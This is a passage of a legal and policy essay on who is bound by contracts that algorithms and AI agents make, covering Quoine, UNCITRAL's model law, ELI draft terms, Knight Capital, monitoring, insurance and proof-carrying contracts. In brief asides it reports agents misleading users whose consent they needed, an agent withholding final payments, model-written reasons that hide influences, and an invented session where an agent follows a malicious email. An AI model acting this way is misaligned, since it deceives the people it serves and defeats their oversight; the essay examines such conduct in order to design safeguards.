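Both courts emphasised that B2C2's software was deterministic. Thorley wrote that such programs "have no mind of their own" and that the law would have to develop for computers that might be said to have one. The majority took "deterministic" to mean that the same input always gives the same output. It added that such a program cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions, as if this were the same thing.

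A learned pricing model can meet the first description after training has ended, although no programmer wrote its responses, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers it. The majority examined the programmer's mind on the assumption that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, and this reasoning fits a learned model badly.

Suppose two resellers use software to shop at the online store with the S$66 printers. One reseller's programmer writes a rule to buy anything priced below 5% of its usual price, because such prices are nearly always errors. The other reseller's programmer trains a program to maximise profit from resale, and it learns the same rule. Each program orders 100 printers, so the shop stands to lose about S$379,000 on each order.

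Under the majority's test, the shop could probably escape its contracts with the first reseller, because that reseller's programmer was targeting pricing errors. A court might hold that any competent programmer should expect software written to seek profit to find such errors. But the shop would also have to show that the second reseller's programmer was acting to take advantage of them, which is hard to show if the programmer never thought about them. Lord Mance's test gives the same result for both resellers, since anyone who saw the printers at S$66 would recognise a mistake.

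| Contract | Majority's test | Lord Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| B2C2's actual trades | Stand | Can be undone |
| The same trades, if Boonen had seen the market emptying and left the software on to profit | Might be undone | Can be undone |
| Printers bought under a written rule that targets errors | Can probably be undone | Can be undone |
| Printers bought under a learned rule | Probably stand | Can be undone |
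| A house bought by software for 5% too much | Stands | Stands |

Neither test helps a firm like Zillow, whose prices were wrong but not absurd.

The majority's test, like other rules that depend on knowledge, gives the second reseller a reason not to check what its program buys. The rule against deliberately ignoring the obvious limits this incentive only if somebody already has a reason to be suspicious. Even a firm that checks its purchases every morning may learn of a mistake too late, as B2C2 did.

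The programmer of a language-model agent is harder to identify, because several companies may have shaped its behaviour. The agent might also write in its notes that a price looks like a mistake and then accept that price. If an employee did that, the employer would probably lose, as the printer buyers did. Under the majority's approach, the agent's note might be irrelevant, because no programmer or operator had read it before the contract was made.

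Thorley left room for a different answer by quoting Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who had written that judges already know how to identify a corporation's governing mind and would no doubt be able to do the same for robots. If a court treated the agent's note as its deployer's knowledge, the shop could rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Under Lord Mance's test, the note would be useful evidence but not essential, because the court would ask what a reasonable person would have thought of the price.

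## Who is bound by an unexpected contract

The Singapore judges assumed that the programs had made contracts and debated whether a mistake could undo them. Some other lawyers ask whether such programs make contracts at all, and others have drafted rules for software that acts in ways its deployer did not expect. Their answers are easiest to compare when applied to a single case.

A bakery owner asks a language-model agent to buy 20 tonnes of flour. Flour usually costs about $500 a tonne, but the agent agrees to pay a mill $2,000 a tonne. The owner never imagined such a price, and her bill is $40,000 instead of the $10,000 she expected. She might argue that there is no contract because nobody at the bakery agreed to the price. Or she might accept that there is a contract but argue that the mill is not entitled to enforce it.

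### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 weakens the owner's argument that nobody agreed. When Scholz wrote her article, 47 states had adopted the Act. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form a contract. Other law determines the contract's terms.

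The owner therefore can't escape the contract just by proving that nobody saw the price. But section 14 only makes it possible to form a contract this way, so she can still rely on mistake, fraud or any other defence that would apply between people. In the act's official commentary, the drafters assumed that a program acts only within its preset programming. They also thought that autonomous programs might appear during the act's useful life, and left courts room to adapt.

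Scholz warns against reading the act as making every algorithmic contract valid. Its stated purpose was to have the law treat electronic records the same as paper ones, so a contract that would be invalid on paper should not become valid because software made it. She also questions whether black-box contracts meet the ordinary legal requirements of assent and consideration.

On assent, she compares the company's general intention to make deals to an illusory promise such as "I'll buy your flour if I feel like it", which leaves the person making it free to do nothing. She cites a 1917 New York case, *Wood v Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, for the rule that an agreement to pursue an objective only when it is profitable is not a contract. The case is an awkward choice because the court enforced the agreement by reading into it a promise to make reasonable efforts.

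The comparison is also flawed because only the owner's instruction to her agent was vague. The agent made the mill a definite promise to pay $2,000 a tonne for 20 tonnes. Companies routinely give human buyers vague instructions, and courts don't treat the resulting purchases as illusory.

Scholz's argument about consideration is even weaker. Modern US courts mostly ask whether the two sides bargained for an exchange, not whether it was fair. She points out that when software bargains, the company doesn't, and she finds this especially thorny when both sides use software. But the bakery promised money to get flour, and the mill promised flour to get money. It is hard to see why the exchange should stop being a bargain because a program chose the numbers.

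### Four reasons for caution

Scholz also gives four policy reasons for limiting the enforcement of black-box contracts, including the loss of information about what people value. She adds that a company's lawyers may prefer that the company not analyse data that could expose it to liability, so the software may ignore information that only the company has.

Another reason is that many firms search their data for patterns and act on whatever they find without knowing why it works. Scholz wants the law to intervene where this practice affects deals between businesses.

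She also wants it to be clear who is responsible for the financial and moral judgments that companies hand over to software. Finally, she worries about social welfare. Powerful companies could use algorithms to charge each customer as much as possible and leave outsiders to bear the costs, while presenting the results as objective. Software that adapts less readily than people do might also preserve today's social hierarchies.

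These reasons support different outcomes for the bakery. If contracts should record what people value, a court should release the owner, because nobody valued the flour at $2,000 a tonne. If somebody must be responsible for the agent's judgment, it should obviously be the owner, who chose the agent and could have given it a price limit. Concern for social welfare might favour the bakery against a large mill with a better agent. But a rule that lets deployers disown bad deals would be just as useful to a supermarket chain buying from a small farm.

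### The algorithm as a constructive agent

Scholz's remedy is to treat the algorithm as a "constructive" agent of the company, meaning an agent for forming contracts. Similar proposals predate hers. A 2009 article by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, which she cites, compared six approaches, ranging from small adjustments of existing law to giving programs legal personality. The second most radical was to treat programs as agents without legal personality.

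Under agency law, a principal (here the company) can authorise an agent in advance, expressly or by implication. It can also ratify what the agent did by knowingly accepting the deal afterwards. Scholz expects ratification to be the main way companies become bound by an algorithm's contracts, because they can't foresee each decision specifically enough to authorise it. A company could also show its intention to be bound by monitoring the program, insuring against its unexpected actions or approving each deal.

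Ratification could give the company a valuable choice. Suppose a deal is equally likely to gain or lose it $100. If the deal is binding from the start, it is worth nothing on average:

½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0

If the company can wait for the result and ratify only when it has gained, the deal is worth $50:

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

When one side's gain is the other's loss, this choice costs the counterparty $50 on average. The choice is worth more when the results are more extreme.

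| Two equally likely results for the company | Average value if binding | Average value if the company may choose |
|---|---|---|
| +$100 or −$100 | $0 | $50 |
| +$200 or −$200 | $0 | $100 |
| +$100 or −$150 | −$25 | $50 |

In the last row, the software loses money on average, but a company that could reject its bad deals would still profit from running it. The company would have less reason to make its software predictable, which is the opposite of what Scholz wants.

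Existing agency law removes much of this problem. Ratification matters only if the agent acted without authority, and an employee whose job is to buy flour usually has authority to agree a price without asking the owner each time. Even an employee who exceeds their instructions can bind the business through apparent authority, if the business's conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee could make the deal. Scholz herself cites a 1975 US case in which a company was bound by an assistant manager who had no such authority, because the company was best placed to control its assistant managers. Applied to algorithms, these rules would bind the company immediately in most cases, without giving it a choice about whether to ratify the contract.

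But the mill may have trouble showing that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to pay four times the usual price, so ratification is most likely to matter for the strangest contracts. Under agency law, as summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the mill may withdraw before the bakery ratifies, and ratification comes too late once circumstances have changed so much that holding the mill to the deal would be unfair. The bakery must ratify the whole deal or none of it. It may also ratify by its conduct, such as knowingly using the flour.

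How much these limits help depends on what the company is waiting to find out. If it is waiting to see how the market moves, a short deadline removes nearly all the value of having a choice. When a deal's value can rise or fall by only $5 in the first hour, the right to decide within that hour is worth $2.50. But if the surprise is in the terms themselves, the owner can read them and reject a bad price or keep a good one within a minute, so the choice is still worth the full $50. The mill's right to withdraw is also of little use if the mill believes it has a binding contract and sees no reason to hurry.

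Scholz does not rely on ratification when she applies her theory to The DAO. She argues that the fund could count as an agent of its investors, so the attacker could keep the money and even sue if the fund failed to deliver it. The investors never accepted the withdrawals after learning of them, so they could be bound only if they had authorised the code in advance. She calls this position "rather harsh" but defends it because it encourages people to design such funds carefully. The same reasoning would bind the bakery to pay $2,000 a tonne, even though her emphasis on ratification would let the owner refuse.

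Agency law also attributes an agent's knowledge and intentions to the principal. Scholz hopes this would help regulators prove intent when a company's algorithm manipulates a market. However, courts would first have to decide what counts as a program's knowledge.

### A model law that starts from the user

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can copy into their legislation. In July 2024, it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2024), which covers the bakery's contract without treating software as an agent. Under article 5, as under section 14 in the United States, the owner can't dispute the contract solely because no person reviewed it.

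Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action the agreement was, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The owner can't deny this "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected", so she has to treat the agreement to buy flour as her own.

The official guide to the model law (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists facts that help identify the user when several companies are involved, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps the system took. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) instead attribute automated decisions to the operator. UNCITRAL avoided the word "operator" because the operator may be a platform that is not a party to the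 contract. The model law leaves open any claim the bakery has against the firm that supplied its agent.

UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Scholz rejects the idea that they are mere tools, but both approaches usually make the deployer responsible. Unlike Scholz's approach, article 7 applies at once, so the deployer can't wait and ratify only the deals she likes.

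Attribution doesn't settle whether the mill can collect the money. The guide leaves that to other law, including the law of mistake, under which the answer may depend on what each party knew. The drafters considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put into use. This was close to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. They rejected it because countries' requirements vary so much, and left judges to decide what was relevant.

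### When the other side should have known

Article 8 may let the owner avoid being bound. The adopted text puts the whole article in square brackets and presents it in a footnote as an option for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Some participants in the drafting thought it unnecessary, and possibly harmful if it interfered with a country's existing contract law. Others thought it could usefully supplement that law.

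The article starts from the principle that businesses bear the risk of their own software, but makes an exception if the following conditions are met.

| Condition | Flour at $2,000 a tonne | Flour at $650 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| The parties have not agreed on a different rule | Met, if their contract is silent | Met, if their contract is silent |
| The bakery is responsible for its agent's action under article 7 | Met | Met |
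| The bakery could not reasonably have expected the action | Probably met | Probably not met |
| The mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it | Probably met | Probably not met |

A court would decide objectively what the bakery could expect, considering the type of transaction, trade customs and the parties' past dealings at the time of the action, regardless of what the owner privately thought. During the drafting, participants described unexpected actions as ones that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known about them from the outset. The owner would surely have refused to pay $2,000. She would have disliked $650, but prices can rise by 30% in a bad year.

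The knowledge condition is met if the mill's sales manager actually realised that something had gone wrong, or if a reasonable person in the mill's situation would have known. The bakery does not have to prove that the mill set a trap, whereas the majority's test in *Quoine* required proof that the programmer had set one.

If all the conditions are met, the mill can't rely on the agreement. According to the guide, this can defeat a claim that a contract exists, or that it includes a particular term. If the agent had agreed to an ordinary price and a ten-year exclusivity commitment, the bakery might therefore escape the commitment and still get the flour. Under ratification, it would have to accept both or neither.

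The test of reasonable expectation produces an awkward result for unpredictable software, and the guide calls unpredictability a distinguishing feature of the AI systems the article mainly covers. The mill could argue that anyone who uses such a system should expect the occasional absurd price, so the exception would protect nobody who understood what they were using. The owner could reply that she expected occasional errors, but not this one. Courts would have to decide how specific an expectation must be, a question the *Quoine* majority also had difficulty with.

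Article 8 may also let the bakery wait before deciding whether to keep the contract, since it stops only the mill from relying on the agreement and sets no deadline for the bakery. If a war pushed flour up to $2,500 a tonne before delivery, the bakery's owner could decide to keep the contract after all. This choice is easier to defend than a general right to ratify, because the bakery would have it only if the mill knew or should have known about the surprise. Otherwise, the mill could still enforce the contract.

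### The Singapore trades under article 8

In *Quoine*, the unexpected actions were the forced purchases of ether for Pulsar and Tomita. Quoine controlled the software that made the purchases, but the purchases reduced the borrowers' debts. The borrowers' agreements with the platform might have settled whose actions these were. If the purchases were the borrowers' actions and article 8's other conditions were met, B2C2 could not rely on them.

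The borrowers could reasonably have expected the platform to buy ether when their collateral ran low. It is much harder to argue that they should have expected it to pay about 250 times the market price, with bitcoin they didn't have. According to the guide, the article covers deterministic programs and systems that work as designed, so neither feature of the trades would have prevented the article from applying.

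B2C2's knowledge is less clear. Nobody at the firm knew about the trades when they happened, so the borrowers would have to rely on what it should have known. If a court imagined a reasonable trader looking at the prices, as Lord Mance did, the condition would be met. But the guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation", and B2C2 had left its software to trade overnight. The guide also sets a time for judging the borrowers' expectations but not for judging B2C2's knowledge. A court might therefore count what B2C2 realised the next morning, though that would be hard on anyone who had resold the bitcoin in the meantime.

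B2C2 could also argue that the parties had agreed otherwise, because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. The guide preserves platform rules that reverse erroneous trades, but Quoine had no valid rule like that. Either side could still have won, though the borrowers would no longer have had to prove anything about the programmer's intentions.

### Three definitions of "unexpected"

Businesses can address unexpected outcomes in their own contracts without waiting for their legislators to adopt the model law. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for Europe, is working with UNCITRAL on clauses for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft dated 28 May 2026 that the institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome.

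- Under Option A, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract.
- Under Option B, it is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the type of system and its purpose.
- Under Option C, it is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set for the system in accordance with the contract.

Suppose the bakery and the mill have a standing contract that allows their software to agree on prices up to $1,000 a tonne. The contract also lets each side set a stricter limit for its own software, and the bakery's owner has set hers at $600. Nobody has limited the quantity.

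| What the agent agrees to buy | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes at $650 | Expected | Probably expected | Unexpected |
| 20 tonnes at $2,000 | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| 500 tonnes at $450 | Expected | Probably unexpected | Probably expected |

In the last purchase, the agent got a good price and broke no limit, but it bought 25 times as much flour as the bakery needs. A definition based on written limits doesn't cover surprises that nobody thought to forbid, which are the ones Scholz calls emergent. Option B can cover them, but the parties might need a judge to decide what was reasonable. Under Option C, the owner might also argue that such a purchase departs from her objective of buying flour for the winter, so the result depends on how precisely she wrote that objective.

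Another weakness of option C is that the mill can't see the $600 limit in the bakery's software and has no reason to doubt an offer of $650. To limit abuse, the draft requires each party to guarantee that its settings match the contract, but the mill may still struggle to prove what the bakery's settings were. None of the definitions includes article 8's test of whether the counterparty should have noticed the surprise, so they can move a loss to an innocent mill, though the mill will at least have agreed to that in advance.

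### Who may reject the deal

The draft's attribution clause first makes each party bear the legal effects of its own system's actions. It then offers four ways to handle an unexpected outcome, which differ in how much choice they give the deployer.

| Version of the clause | What happens after an unexpected purchase |
|---|---|
| A | The bakery is not bound |
| B | The bakery can object promptly, but the mill has to agree to release it |
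| C | The bakery is not bound and must promptly say so, or it can promptly accept the deal |
| D | The bakery can avoid being bound by promptly saying so, but is bound if it says nothing |

If the clause in version A means that there is no contract at all, the bakery may lose its lucky bargains along with its bad deals, because it could not choose to keep the bargains. Version B gives the bakery little protection against a bad deal, because a mill that stands to gain $30,000 has no financial reason to agree, except perhaps to keep a customer.

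Versions C and D again give the owner the free choice that makes ratification troublesome. She can keep a good deal by accepting it in C or by saying nothing in D. Having to give notice promptly stops her from waiting for the market to move, but she can still read the terms before deciding. Version D is clear that silence binds her, but Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner don't say what happens in version C if she sends no notice either way.

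The value of the choice also depends on how the parties define "unexpected". With the strict private limit of Option C, the bakery could reject many ordinary deals. If the contract defines only prices above $1,000 as unexpected, the bakery could rarely reject anything. The mill might reasonably ask for a higher price if the contract uses the wider definition.

An owner who switches to another agent could lose this protection. The parties can list the systems they may use. The draft offers a clause that makes a party that uses an unlisted system bear the effects and compensate the other side for its losses. An optional provision also stops that party from rejecting unexpected outcomes.

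All these clauses apply only between parties that have agreed to them, so they suit a bakery that buys from the same mill every month or uses a marketplace whose rules include them. An agent that finds a new mill on the open web would have no such contract to rely on. The clauses may also change, since the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the end of the project, which will also cover consumer contracts.

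### Consumers and chatbots

A consumer can face an unexpected contract through their own agent or a company's. The European Law Institute has already adopted a separate set of model rules on consumers' digital assistants. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles on the design and supply of assistants, the contracts made with them and suppliers' liability to third parties. The rules are proposals and have no legal force of their own.

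These rules are broader than UNCITRAL's because they also cover the contract under which the consumer obtained the assistant. That matters if an assistant buys 50 printers when its user wanted one. The shop may have done nothing wrong, while the supplier may have designed the assistant badly. A rule that covers only the purchase can put the loss on the user or the shop, but not on the supplier.

European Union law already gives consumers another way out of many such purchases. They can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions such as goods made to order and hotel rooms booked for specific dates. If the right also covers purchases by a consumer's assistant, as seems likely, the user could return the extra printers without proving that anything unexpected had happened. Ratification would give a company the same kind of free choice, but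 legislators deliberately gave this right to consumers because they consider them the weaker side.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is a Canadian case about a company's own chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline did not give these discounts after travel, as another page on the site correctly stated. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

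British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent in giving him inaccurate information and that he had reasonably relied on it. It did not decide that companies must honour whatever their chatbots promise, although the case is often cited as proof that they must. The damages covered the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare, so he received about as much as he would have if the tribunal had enforced the promise. The result would be different for a customer who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to sell a new car for $1. That customer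 could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the price, and under article 8 would be expected to know that the dealer had not intended it.

The European Commission has considered putting rules like these into EU law. In August 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that its options included using UNCITRAL's model law or creating softer tools, such as recommendations and voluntary contract terms. By October, the softer approach had broad support, and businesses and other interested parties urged caution about new binding rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts*).

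The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* shows that the Commission has taken that route. In July 2026, an expert group began helping it develop model terms and advice on choosing AI contracting systems, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. The bakery's owner could eventually copy such terms into her contracts, but they would help her only if the mill agreed to them before the agent placed its order.

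## Limits, monitoring and other ways to contain surprises

Contract terms can shift the loss from an unexpected purchase to the other party, but they do not eliminate it. Firms can also try to keep such losses small, or to notice the problem before it affects thousands of contracts.

### Caps on price and total exposure

Suppose a wholesaler's software normally buys 300 items a day at about $100 each, which is what they resell for. A check refuses any price above $150, so the wholesaler loses at most about $50 on each item. But if a fault makes the software buy 10,000 items at $150, the wholesaler loses about $500,000. A second limit of $60,000 on the day's total spending would stop the software after 400 of these purchases and keep the loss to about $20,000.

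The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its order router malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the cause. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place, and it later moved the counter that this code used to detect when a customer's order was complete. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On the eighth server that setting still switched on the old code, which kept sending orders to exchanges because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

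Knight's router made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. The average loss was about $115 per trade, so a per-trade loss limit would have had to be very tight to help. Knight had a price cap that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the customer's order arrived, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

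Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second, before anyone could have reacted. An SEC rule already required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset firm-wide limit. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

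This was a plain malfunction, but an exposure limit works the same way whatever the cause, and people can set one without understanding the algorithm. It can stop a single absurd output, cap the damage from a bad strategy and end a spiral like the Amazon booksellers'. It won't prevent a petrol price that is 3 cents too high. It can also block profitable purchases, as the wholesaler's $60,000 limit would whenever business tripled.

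An automatic safeguard may need limits of its own. Quoine's platform bought ether at 250 times the market price to protect itself against borrowers who might not repay.

A trading halt stops everyone in a market, so it can interrupt an outcome that firms produce together and that no single firm's limit would catch. The five-second pause during the flash crash may have helped the futures recover, but it did not cover individual shares, whose prices became most extreme afterwards. Halts also block legitimate trades, and traders who expect one may rush to sell first. A firm can halt its own software with less disruption. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but no procedure for halting the router.

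### A second algorithm that watches the first

Scholz suggested that a company could run a "stalking algorithm" to report in real time what the contracting algorithm was doing and offer possible explanations. She meant this, like insurance and human approval, as evidence of an intention to be bound, and she did not test whether any of the three prevents losses.

Reporting what an algorithm does is the easier part of monitoring it. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed a problem before anyone knew the cause, because 212 orders had gone in and millions were coming out.

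But a person or program has to act on the report. Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior employees saw the position growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

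False alarms make it harder for staff to stay attentive. Suppose a monitoring program checks 10,000 contracts a day, of which 10 are bad. It catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Staff then receive about 109 alerts a day, and only nine are real.

Explaining an algorithm's behaviour is hard, especially if a monitor relies on a language model's written reasons, which can leave out what influenced its answer. Counting the algorithm's actions may work better. If an agent withheld the final payment in nine contracts out of ten, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the catering experiment, a simple tally would reveal the strategy, though someone would have to think of counting final payments. A monitor that sees only one firm's contracts also can't tell whether a high price depends on how a rival's program responds.

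### Approving every contract

Scholz calls a human approval step the simplest of her three measures, but it takes a lot of labor when there are many contracts. At two minutes per contract, approving 10,000 contracts a day takes about 333 hours, the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. If they earn $30 an hour, approval costs $1 per contract, which is trivial when the contract is for a car but a lot when it is for a pizza. Human approval is impossible in high-frequency trading, where deals take milliseconds.

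Each reviewer would approve 240 contracts a day. If one contract in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer would see one about every four days, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. A firm could ask people to review only the 109 contracts that the watcher flagged, which takes less than four hours in total, but it would then miss the bad contract that the watcher didn't flag.

Reviewers also depend on what they are shown. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested sometimes misled the users whose consent they needed, so reviewers need to see the original messages and final terms rather than the agent's summary. Human judgment can also make prices worse. If the shareholders' account of Zillow is right, managers raised offers that were already too high.

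A reviewer who sees one contract at a time may well stop a purchase of flour at four times the usual price. But they would probably not notice that customers in one district pay $20 more than those in another, because each price looks ordinary by itself.

Approval can also count against the firm in law. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the firm would probably lose its bargain if a reviewer had seen and approved an order for laser printers at S$66.

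### What insurance covers

Insurance pays for losses after a surprise. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave many unmentioned. The insurance broker Aon puts over 90% of insured AI risk in this unmentioned, or "silent", category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

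Customers used to benefit when an insurance policy did not mention AI, because a broad policy covers whatever it does not exclude. Insurers are now quickly adding exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

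It is unclear whether the standard generative AI exclusions apply to pricing software. They define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language-model agent clearly fits this definition, but a learned model that produces only a number may or may not. The question hardly matters for most bad contracts, because the forms exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and a loss from overpaying for flour doesn't fall into any of these categories.

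Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, sounds more promising. But it generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, as the law firm Stewarts points out in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). A firm might struggle to show one if its agent did something nobody had thought to prevent.

New insurance policies cover AI directly. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027 according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Its triggers include an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or producing inaccurate outputs (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

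Suppose the bakery owner had such a policy when her agent agreed to pay $2,000 a tonne. If she had set a limit of $600, the agent would have exceeded its authority, and she would have a good claim. If she had asked only for a good price, she would have to argue that the price was an inaccurate output. Such insurance seems to work best for firms that have already written down what their software may do.

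Bloomberg Law reports that other AI insurance policies cover only a model the customer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and that some exclude black-box systems the customer can't explain. Scholz recommended insurance for those black-box systems.

Insurers have reason to be cautious, because many firms rely on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million, and an insurer with $50 million can cover it. If all the firms use one model that fails for all of them or none, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies such correlated losses as a threat to insurability, but argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

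### Simulated markets

Before selling a policy, insurers often run an AI system in simulations to test how likely it is to make errors. Hindustan Times describes this as a de facto audit. A firm can do the same before it releases a pricing algorithm, by having it trade with programs that stand in for its rivals. Unlike a cap or a reviewer, a simulation can reveal an outcome that the programs produce together before it affects any customer.

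Fixed rules take little effort to test. If bordeebook had tested its rule against any rival that priced slightly lower, it would have seen prices grow about tenfold in ten rounds.

How a learning algorithm behaves depends on its rivals. High prices can depend on programs having trained together, so a firm that tests its algorithm against stand-ins might see competitive prices, then release it into a market where it and the real rivals gradually learn to charge more. Letting the programs keep learning during the simulation would help, but competitors' software is usually secret.

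Testing every combination of rival programs also takes much more work as the number of competitors grows. With 20 possible programs, there are 210 combinations for two competitors and 8,855 for four. Varying costs or demand adds more cases to test.

A firm may still release an algorithm that led to high prices in simulation, since that result also indicates that the product will be profitable. Simulation is therefore more reliable for containing surprises that would hurt the firm itself.

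### Outside audits of prices

An outside auditor needs only prices and some information about who paid them, not the code. The strongest evidence that audits can change a firm's behaviour is that Instacart ended its price tests in the same month that two advocacy groups published their investigation.

Audits suit patterns across many contracts, such as higher prices for one group of customers. The number of customers an auditor needs depends on how large the difference is. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical confidence, an auditor who compares two groups needs roughly the following number of customers in each:

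16 × (typical spread of prices ÷ difference between the groups)²

If prices within each group typically vary by $8, detecting a $4 difference between groups takes 64 customers per group, and detecting a $1 difference takes 1,024. Volunteers with shopping baskets can therefore find large differences, but finding small ones that affect millions of people requires company records or official data like Chicago's trip records.

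An audit can also find a collective outcome that no single firm could see in its own sales, as the study of German petrol stations did. But the study's first working paper appeared about three years after the software became widely available, and drivers paid the higher margins in the meantime.

### Contracts that need a proof for every step

A more ambitious proposal would prevent some breaches instead of detecting them later. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe an agent that runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which controls the money and documents that the agent's contract covers. For each action, such as a payment or a booking, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the action.

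Let *s* be the current situation, *s*′ a situation that the action might lead to, and *C* the contract's clauses. The agent must prove that

*C*(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ that the action could produce,

whichever situation *s* it is really in, among those that fit what it can see and satisfy the clauses so far. A description of each tool, agreed in advance, determines which results are possible.

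In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most €2,000. Suppose the agent has already committed €900, and the booking tool's description allows for fees of up to 5%. The agent can book a hotel for €1,000, because the total with fees would be at most €1,950, but not one for €1,080, because the total could reach €2,034. An ordinary program could check a sum like this without a proof. Proofs become useful when a clause is too complicated for anyone to write a rule that decides every case in advance.

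The trip contract also requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. In an invented session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, then tries to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. The Airlock refuses both requests. It only checks whether the proof is correct, so it does not detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

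Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, even a malicious one, if the Airlock isolates the agent and the tool descriptions are accurate. If a hotel charges a 10% fee when the description allows only 5%, the guarantee fails. They have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time, or what the system costs to run.

Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an enforceable agreement "need not be the agreement its parties intended". A contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to say that the dates must match. The agent could then prove that it followed every step and still deliver a useless trip. The DAO's investors had the same problem when its rules ran exactly as written. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody would want, and showing these to the parties before they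 sign.

The system can block any single output or strategy that breaks a clause, but not a surprise that the clauses permit. So far it handles only one agent under one contract, so it does not address how prices develop across a market. It could even make some collective outcomes worse, because binding commitments can also sustain harmful coordination. For example, two petrol stations might make a binding promise to each other never to cut prices.

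### What the other side can do

A party to a contract usually can't inspect the other side's algorithm, but it can often arrange the deal so that it doesn't have to trust that algorithm. Under a proof-carrying contract, for example, the Airlock could hold a caterer's final payment from the start and release it once the caterer's agent proved that the work was complete. This would prevent the customer from withholding the payment and the caterer from collecting it early. Both sides can check which software the Airlock is running, even if a third party hosts it, but they would still need a reliable record of whether the food arrived.

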